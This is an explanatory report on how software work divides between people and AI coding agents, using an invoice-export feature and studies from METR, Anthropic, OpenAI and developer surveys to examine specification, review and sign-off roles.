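# Which human roles remain in software work when AI agents write most of the code

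## How software is made and what agents have taken over

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task described in words, edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Developers began using such agents widely in 2025, and at the leading AI companies agents now write most of the code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

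Writing code is only one stage of making software. People still decide what a program should do, judge whether it does it, and approve what reaches users. Each of these is a remaining role, a task that people still perform after agents have taken over most of the code writing. The people in these roles are best placed to notice that an agent has built the wrong thing or something dangerous, so their daily work, and how much they can see while doing it, also matters outside the software industry.

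### One feature, from request to upkeep

Suppose a small company sells invoicing software over the web, and several customers write in to say they want to get their invoices out of the product and send them to an accountant. This is a requirement, which is a description of a need from the user's side that doesn't yet specify how to meet it.

Someone at the company turns the requirement into a specification, a statement of what the software must do that can be used to check the result. In this case, pressing "Export" must produce a spreadsheet file of only that customer's invoices, one per line, for the dates the customer picked. The person writing the specification has to settle questions the request left open, such as whether to include cancelled invoices and which currency to use for foreign sales.

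The next step is design. The company could build the file while the customer waits, which is simple but fails for a customer with a million invoices. Or it could build the file in the background and email a link, which needs a queue, storage and an expiry date. Design is part of decomposition, which means dividing a goal into pieces that can be built and checked separately. Here the pieces might be a database query, a file writer, a permission check and a button.

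Teams usually record each piece of work as an issue, an entry in a shared tracker. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual next steps. A developer takes the issue and works on a branch, a separate line of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. From time to time, the developer saves a group of related changes as a commit, with a short description. The team can reverse a commit later.

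The developer also writes tests, small programs that run the new code on known input and compare the output with the expected answer, such as three lines for three invoices. Passing tests show that the code does what whoever wrote them had in mind. Acceptance testing means deciding from the software's behaviour whether it does what its users need. A feature can pass every automated test and still fail acceptance testing. For example, somebody might open the exported file in the accountant's spreadsheet program and find that the leading zeros are missing from all the customer numbers.

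The developer submits the finished branch to colleagues as a pull request, a set of code changes proposed for review and merging. In code review, another developer reads the change before it enters the main branch and may ask for revisions. A careful reviewer might notice that the permission check confirms that the user has logged in but doesn't check whose invoices the user is requesting. Integration means merging the change into the whole system so that everything still works together. Export code that worked on its branch can break because a colleague changed how the system stores currencies that same week. A release then makes a numbered version of the software available to users. Many teams require a named person to sign off on the merge, the release or both, and that person takes responsibility for the result.

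The feature then goes into operation and needs maintenance for as long as it exists. For example, a new tax rule adds a column, or the largest customer's export times out at the end of every month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's use of its own models, gives "The export button isn't working, please fix it" as an example of the work a less experienced employee receives. The stages also don't always happen in order. The question about cancelled invoices may well not come up until someone is halfway through the database query, and then the work goes back to specification.

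### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues, who study more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub, sort AI coding tools into three generations. The first is autocomplete, which proposes the next few lines based on the surrounding code or a comment in plain language. GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted autocomplete tool, in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT. The developer of the export feature starts a function, sees a suggestion, and accepts, edits or ignores it. The rest of the process, from request to release, stays the same. Chatbots soon let developers describe a problem and get code in reply, but developers still had to paste that code into place themselves.

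Interactive agents followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent navigates the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, reads intermediate results, approves changes and remains responsible for fitting them into the rest of the system. A correction or redirection during the run ("use the customer's date format") is an intervention. Anthropic studied about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and put average use at 20 hours per person per week.

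An autonomous agent works on a task without the developer present. GitHub introduced one in May 2025 that developers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer is then notified and can merge the change, ask for revisions or reject it. For the export feature, a person writes the issue and later reads the pull request.

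The difference between the two kinds of agent lies more in how people use them than in the product, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in either mode. People have been delegating longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those durations, and OpenAI treats them as directional rather than exact. Within OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. That requires several agents running in parallel, and no one could watch all of their work from start to finish.

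Demirer and colleagues express the developer's changing part in a formula. At each stage of production, the useful input is

B × (hours spent producing) + the smaller of (AI output) and (φ × hours spent reviewing).

B is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's own work, and φ is the amount of AI output that a person can clear in an hour of review. Autocomplete raises B only at the code-writing stage. Interactive agents produce code and files for people to review, and speed up people's own work on commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce the work up to and including the pull request. If agents open 20 pull requests in a day and a developer who can review four an hour (φ = 4) has two hours free, the developer can clear eight that day. The other twelve don't count as output until someone reviews them.

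This model treats unreviewed AI output as worthless, but a real team can merge changes that nobody has read and get working software, along with any defects in it. Its chain also begins with lines of code, so it excludes requirements and specifications, although the economists suggest that the same logic would extend to design work.

### What "most of the code" counts

If an agent writes 597 of the 600 lines in the export feature in four commits, and the developer then corrects the other three lines in a fifth, the agent's share is 99.5% by lines and 80% by commits. The feature is a single merged pull request with two authors, so the agent's share by that measure depends on who gets the credit. Published percentages also differ in what they count, and companies do not always state the unit.

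Anthropic has been the most explicit about how much of its code AI writes. In May 2026, it attributed more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Its executives had been quoting 90% or more. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which never reach production. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share, because the company's attribution records have gaps and the remaining lines include files that other programs generated. The prospectus figure for September, over 90%, refers to "contributions" to the code rather than lines merged, so some of the apparent rise since May may come from the change of wording.

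When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, he added that this was true on many teams, "not uniformly". The figure was then repeated as if it applied to the whole company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that AI's share of merged lines across the company was more like 50%.

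Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated. The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes the fuller wording, "AI-generated & approved by engineers". Engineers therefore approve the code counted in Google's figure, but the figure doesn't measure how closely they review it.

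Other figures cited alongside these measure different things. OpenAI says its average engineer generates 99% of output tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) with Codex, but this compares Codex with ChatGPT and doesn't measure how much code people write themselves. Another figure covers a single, atypical engineer. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months.

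There is less evidence from outside the leading companies. The code-analysis company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. "Assisted" is a broad term that can include a function a developer wrote with autocomplete switched on. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* cites the survey alongside Google's figure and notes that the share for the whole industry has not been measured.

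### Why a share of code is not a share of work

Most of the stages in the export example produce no code. One person decides what happens to cancelled invoices, a reviewer catches the faulty permission check, and a tester notices the missing zeros. Each may spend a morning on the feature without writing any code, and that work remains even if agents write every line.

How much time a team saves depends on how much of its time went into writing code. Suppose, for illustration, that the share was 30%. Agents that cut this to zero would leave the other 70% in place, so the team could get through at most about 1.4 times as much work as before (1 divided by 0.7). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic cites it in describing how human review became a bottleneck as agents pushed more code through the organisation. In the GitHub data, too, developers who had adopted all three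 generations of tools made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

AI's share of code can also rise because the total has grown. If a developer still writes 100 lines a day and agents add 900, the AI share is 90%, even though the developer types as much as before. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press's report on the company's prospectus. If Claude did not write a tenth of that code, that tenth alone would be more than 4.5 times the 2024 volume. Cherny's account makes it unlikely that Anthropic's engineers type more than they used to, but the two published figures don't show whether they do. Useful work per engineer is also unlikely to have grown 45-fold. When the multiple was 8, in the second quarter, Anthropic called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain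 in productivity.

Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In the same month, Claude wrote over nine tenths of the code for that work. Comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of how much of the work lies beyond writing code, because research and development covers more than software and leading is a stricter test than contributing.

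### Tasks, roles and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a result, such as fixing the export button or reviewing one pull request. A role is a standing responsibility for tasks of one kind, such as reviewing changes to the billing code, and it continues even when the person doing it changes. A job is a paid position, and most software jobs combine several roles with many tasks that no one wrote down.

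Agents took over small tasks first and have been moving up to larger ones. Anthropic describes a ladder that its employees climb with experience. At the bottom, someone else has specified the task, as with the export button. Further up, an employee receives a goal ("Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load") and works out the approach. At the top, people decide what the team should build next quarter. On the most open-ended problems that staff gave to Claude Code, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model graded the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction, so an error that the engineer also missed could count as a success. Even allowing for such errors, agents have moved well into the middle of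 the ladder, where, by Anthropic's account, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

A role can remain even when agents take over much of its work and fewer people are needed to do it. Suppose ten developers each spend four hours a week on code review, and an automated reviewer then handles all but the riskiest changes, leaving eight hours of human reading a week. Two people can do that in the same four hours each, so the review role remains, but the other eight developers no longer do it. Whether those eight keep their jobs depends on what else their jobs involve and how much more software the company wants.

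Tasks can also move from one job to another. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. A finance employee who has an agent build a small export tool is doing a developer's task, and may well be the only person who checks the result.

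## Measuring who does what: experiments, telemetry and surveys

Experiments, telemetry and surveys each show part of how a developer and an agent divide work such as the invoice export. In an experiment, developers build some features with AI and others without, assigned at random, and the researcher compares the hours. Random assignment keeps the easier features from being systematically given to AI, but the hours don't show who settled the question about cancelled invoices. Telemetry, the usage records that development tools collect automatically, can show who settled it, unless the developer did so over lunch with a colleague. Researchers can ask about that conversation in a survey, but the developer may misjudge how much the agent contributed. Benchmarks don't measure the human share of the work at all. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and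 colleagues, 2026), for example, tracks time horizons for agents working alone.

### Two experiments with open-source developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers differed in how much they had used language models before, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The developers believed AI had made them faster, and their estimates differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

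That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. The gap between what developers believed and the measured results still matters, because much of the later evidence relies on developers' self-reports.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Developers described each task in writing before learning whether AI was allowed, and afterwards recorded how long it took. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to AI's effect on these developers.

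The problem was which developers took part and which work they submitted. Participants had to do about half of their submitted work without AI, and a growing share of developers refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The developers who stayed away tended to be those who expected the most from AI.

Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to issues that would take 20 hours by hand. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with an agent. AI cuts the total for all ten from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the first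 eight, the experiment shows no effect.

Random assignment can't fix this because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. The groups can also become unbalanced after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the completed tasks would underestimate how long such work takes without AI. Task times also became hard to measure because developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited.

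METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, although the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports that conclusion. It estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can partly tell in advance where AI will help, the tasks they withheld were probably ones where it would have helped more.

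The design is hard to fix. METR could assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment, which would stop them from picking tasks, but even more of them would then refuse to take part. It could set the tasks itself, but it would then be studying work that nobody had chosen to do. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

METR's later work on speedup has used other methods. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) draws on access to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.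 This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment also concerns the pace of a company's research as a whole, which is only indirectly related to the hours a developer spends on a task.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show how the developer and the agent divide the work. A 20% time saving could come from an agent that writes all the code while the developer spends longer reading it, or from one that does a fifth of the tasks alone.

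### Who decides in a Claude Code session

Session records give more direct evidence of how people and agents divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It labelled decisions about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done as planning, and decisions about matters such as which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run as execution. The model then credited each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave every session one score for planning and one for execution.

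On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the export feature, a developer's instruction to leave out cancelled invoices would count as planning. So would Claude's decision to build the file in the background and email a link, because it is a choice of approach. The 30% of planning decisions Claude makes can therefore include design choices and even how to judge when the work is finished.

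These shares give every decision equal weight. If a developer makes nine small planning choices and Claude makes a tenth that exposes every customer's invoices, planning in that session counts as 90% human. The method also covers only what is in the transcript, so a long argument among colleagues about currencies may appear as one line of instruction.

Anthropic checked some of its classifications against telemetry. More than 90% of the sessions that its model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. Telemetry does not record who made a decision, so the 70% and 20% figures are harder to verify. Anthropic says its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which is a fairly loose standard.

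A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and response. Claude took around ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight actions per round when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. People who delegate more of the planning thus also let Claude do more work between check-ins.

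The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. An agent working alone on an issue has to decide whatever the issue left open, or stop and wait. The human share of planning may well be lower than 70% in non-interactive use, but nobody has published a comparable count.

Over the seven months, agent use shifted from code towards the work around it. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. The share spent operating software, for example by deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%.

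### What expertise changed

Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them, and not on job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spotting the case it gets wrong at month-end.

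Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts also succeeded more often. Under Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, a session counts only if a model judges that the person achieved their goal and there is at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and expertise beyond that added little.

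The difference was larger when something went wrong. Among sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%.

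Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, by people in the same broad occupational group, so the pattern does not simply reflect experts choosing easier work. But a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two measures are not independent. Asking Claude to verify things raises both scores, because it makes the user look knowledgeable and produces the passing tests that count as hard evidence. When Claude keeps correcting the user, the user will look inexpert and the session is also likely to go badly. Some of the measured benefit of expertise may therefore come from how users' behavior appears in the transcript. The accountant's example still makes it believable that expertise helps, since someone who doesn't know the reconciliation rules can neither state them nor notice when a script breaks them.

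### OpenAI's measurements of its own researchers

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how its research staff use agents, but their workplace is unusual. AI researchers run experiments on costly computing clusters, can often measure whether an idea worked, and build many of their own tools. A company that sells invoicing software must consult customers and maintain old code, and it has far less money to spend on agents. According to The Rundown AI, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices.

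For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company sorted the output of its coding agents into six phases of research work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training, evaluations and hardware.
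- Analyse experiments and models.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

In January 2026, most agent output was research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

That last finding is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. Deciding to cancel a project takes a sentence while building a dataset takes thousands of lines, so agents could influence many decisions even if planning made up a tiny share of tokens. OpenAI does say that its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and that people make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying its systems.

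The intervention figures are more direct. OpenAI used an agent to classify whether researchers' requests had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These interventions would not be visible in the finished work alone.

OpenAI's second instalment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November and estimated how often coding agents succeed without any intervention. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other 54% of the shorter tasks in October either failed or needed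 a person's help.

The average combines kinds of work that need very different amounts of human help, even within one research department at one company. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could change the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. For example, an agent that succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones has an overall success rate of 24% if one task in five is easy, and 45% if half are. The shift at OpenAI may have been toward harder tasks, since the September figures showed researchers delegating higher-level and longer work over time. In that case, the raw rise would understate the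 improvement. Sorting tasks by estimated length removes only part of the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

Researchers were also running more agents at once. More than two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI, and agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

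Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with tasks weighted by human working time. The figure covers all of that work, whereas OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

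### What developers say about the split

Such evidence goes out of date quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who typically said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work, but the models of November 2025 then made agents considerably more reliable. The figure also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of everything a person does, including meetings and decisions that nobody would hand to an agent.

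Estimates of speed are even less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected such a gap. For example, a researcher may use an agent to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, which counts in full towards speed but adds little value if the project barely needed a dashboard.

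METR's staff, who know about the 40-point error in the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented.

Asking people who does a task is probably safer than asking how much time they saved. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked who does each of 19 tasks, with five possible answers from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". They surveyed people in August and September 2026 and analysed 242 responses, including 171 from people who use coding agents at least monthly. The table shows these agent users' answers for eight of the tasks, with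 the two answers at the human end merged into one, and likewise the two at the agent end.

| Task | Human | About equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Saying what a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
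| Splitting work into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing and checking with automated tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Mechanical clean-up and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

Review stands out because users are split on who should do it. Only 28% chose "about equally", although the average answer falls almost exactly there, and as many would leave review mainly to the agent as mainly to a person. Since 86% want a human to make the final judgment, at least a fifth of these users must want a person to approve changes that an agent has mainly reviewed. One respondent described where this can lead: "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works."

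Ververs and colleagues asked who *should* do each task, so the answers mix what developers do with what they think is right. Busy developers may give the final judgment less attention than the 86% figure suggests. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, although German and other respondents gave very similar answers. Developers who did not use agents ranked the tasks in much the same order but gave people a larger share of nearly all of them.

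To see what had changed, Ververs and colleagues compared the answers with the writings of four prominent developers, including Willison, who adopted agents early, in 2025. The four made the decisions about goals, design and acceptance themselves and used agents in supporting roles. Most of that division still held in 2026, but humans now shared two of their tasks with agents: judging which information matters for a task, and splitting work into reviewable chunks. The researchers attribute the shift to agents that plan better and manage more of their own context, the material available to a model while it works.

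The split between developer and agent also depends on how familiar the developer is with the task. About a third of agent users preferred to work closely with the agent throughout a familiar task with an easily checked result, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes.

### Where the methods agree

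Anthropic's session data show what people did, the survey by Ververs and colleagues covers what developers think is right, and OpenAI's figures show which tasks researchers gave to agents and how those tasks turned out. The three sources have different weaknesses, but all place the choice of goals mainly with people and most of the execution with agents. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the samples were less alike. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents they studied, and many survey respondents were heavy AI users.

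Estimates of how much time agents save vary much more than findings on who does what. Experiments give modest estimates that are probably too low, and surveys give large ones that are probably too high. The evidence on who does what is firmer because a developer can be badly wrong about the hours saved and still know who made a particular decision, such as leaving out the cancelled invoices.

The division of work between people and agents is unsettled for the steps between setting a goal and writing the code. Claude makes nearly a third of planning decisions in interactive sessions, and developers who use agents are evenly split over who should review a change. Longer tasks often still need a person to step in partway, though less often than in the spring of 2026. The 2025 adopters treated dividing up the work as a human task, but a year later more agent users would give it mainly to the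 agent than keep it mainly for themselves.

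## Specification: saying what the software should do

Most developers who use agents want a person to decide what a task must achieve, but fewer want a person to take the lead in developing the specification or plan that records that decision. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 54% of agent users would have the human do most of this work, 31% would split it equally, and 15% would leave most of it to the agent.

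A specification states what the software must do. People often confuse it with requirements, prompts, plans and tests. The requirement behind the export feature is only that customers need to get invoices to an accountant. A prompt is whatever text someone gives an agent, from one line to a whole specification, and it is often lost when the chat session ends. A plan describes how to build the feature. A test covers a single case. The test with three invoices passes even if the program also gives another company's invoices to anyone who asks, whereas the specification's rule "only that customer's invoices" covers every customer.

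In practice, specifications often describe both what the software should do and how to build it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines specification-first development, in which developers and agents write a specification before the code, through interviews with 21 practitioners and a review of 266 active code repositories. In those repositories, 77.6% of specifications did both. Developers added detail about how to build the software when they doubted the agent's ability or when the agent couldn't know about an internal system. But a specification full of function names goes out of date when someone reorganises the code, even if the intended behaviour stays the same.

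### What the export request leaves open

Suppose a product manager types "Let customers export their invoices" and an agent builds the feature without asking any questions. The table lists some decisions the request leaves open, with a choice an agent could plausibly make for each.

| Open question | Plausible choice | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Every column in the invoice table | Private notes about late payers go to an outside accountant |
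| What format? | Plain text with American dates | A German accountant's spreadsheet turns 3 April into 4 March |
| Whose permission? | Anyone with a login | A temporary employee can download five years of sales |
| What about deleted records? | Include them, because the database only hides them | The file contains the address of a client who asked for its removal |
| How long does the download link work? | Indefinitely | Anyone who receives the forwarded email can open the file |

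The opposite choice can also cause trouble. Leaving out deleted invoices creates gaps in the numbering that a tax inspector may ask about.

All of these choices fit the request, so the agent has not disobeyed anyone. But a rule about who may take financial records out of a company is a policy, and nobody decided on this one. The rule can then spread as support staff tell customers that any user can export, and the next agent copies the same permission check into a new export of client addresses.

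Human developers have always filled gaps in specifications too. But a developer who writes the database query by hand will probably come across the marker for deleted records and can ask a colleague about it, while one who delegates the query may never see the marker.

Agents seem to be weakest on this kind of question. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared what three agents worked out before coding with a validated list of what they needed to know. All three did best on the intent and scope of a task. Averaged over six models, Codex covered only 41.9% of the points about data semantics (what the data represent and what must always be true of them).

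### The argument for disposable code

Some engineers think the specification should become the real program. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, calls the most radical version "spec-as-source": people edit only the specification, and a tool generates all the code from it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. People can write down all the behaviour they care about in language that an agent can use.
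2. An agent can reliably turn that text into a program that behaves accordingly.
3. This is cheap enough to repeat whenever the text changes.
4. If two programs both satisfy the text, nobody has a reason to prefer one of them.

If all four hold, correcting the code by hand is pointless because the next rebuild will erase the correction. Reviewers should read the specification, and the code becomes like compiler output, which programmers rarely look at.

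*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) gives experimental evidence for the second and third premises. A language model wrote a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, and Claude Code built the agent from it with no manual edits. The new agent then built a working version of itself from the same specification. Monperrus checked both programs by hand. This was a favourable case, since models' training data includes many coding agents and a language model supplies most of such a program's abilities when it runs. Monperrus leaves open whether the method works for much longer specifications, but cites one project with a 34,900-word specification.

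The first premise is easiest to believe for small, self-contained software. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) announced a library of five functions that turn timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago". The library contains a specification and tests but no code, and its creator has gotten it to work in seven programming languages. Piskala also points to industrial tools that generate certified code for embedded devices from Simulink models. But those models use a notation with a defined meaning. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) notes that descriptions in ordinary language lack the guarantees of formal specifications, which can support a mathematical proof.

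The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose the accountant has a spreadsheet that reads the invoice total from the sixth column. A rebuild from the same text puts the total in the seventh, because nobody specified the column order. The new program satisfies the specification but breaks the accountant's spreadsheet. LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026) warns that security, debugging and compliance are also harder when software has no canonical version. An engineer investigating a leak, for example, needs to know which program was running at the time.

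### Why writing it down may be just as hard

One long-standing objection is that a specification precise enough to determine a program's behaviour is already code. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez defends it in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), using the example of Symphony, OpenAI's program for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited people to have an agent build the program from it. The specification lists database fields and gives a formula for the delay after a failed attempt, which starts at ten seconds and doubles each time up to a limit. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs and then made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

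A single trial with a model from early 2026 is weak evidence about what agents can do now, but the point about precision is stronger. If the delay matters, somebody has to choose it, and writing that choice in English takes at least as much thought as writing it in code.

But a specification doesn't have to settle every choice. Symphony's is a sixth of the length of OpenAI's implementation, which saves work if nobody minds leaving the remaining choices to the agent. In the export feature, the agent can choose the variable names but not the permission rule. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* takes this middle position, recommending enough structure, examples and automatic checks to make the intent concrete. It is hard to tell in advance which choices are safe to leave out.

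Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, distinguished two kinds of difficulty in software in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. Better tools remove the accidental difficulties, such as expressing an idea in a programming language. The essential difficulties lie in working out the data, the rules and how they interact. Brooks thought the hardest part was deciding exactly what to build, and that clients could not completely specify a modern product before trying some versions of it. He excepted programs such as sorting routines, where a few parameters define the problem and good methods already exist. The library for phrases like "3 hours ago" fits that exception. Agents now write programs well outside it, but they haven't made it any easier to decide, for example, what should happen to cancelled invoices.

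Records of real projects are consistent with Brooks's view. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations between clients and freelancers about software jobs worth at least $4,000 on the jobs site Upwork. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and 31% came up later. The timestamps don't show whether clients thought of the later requirements because they had seen a working version.

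In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it sensibly. He described a team that took over a compiler with full documentation and advice from its original developers. The new team repeatedly proposed extensions that ignored facilities already built into the design, and the original developers saw the problem at once. If Naur is right, people who write only specifications may never acquire the understanding they need to write the next specification well.

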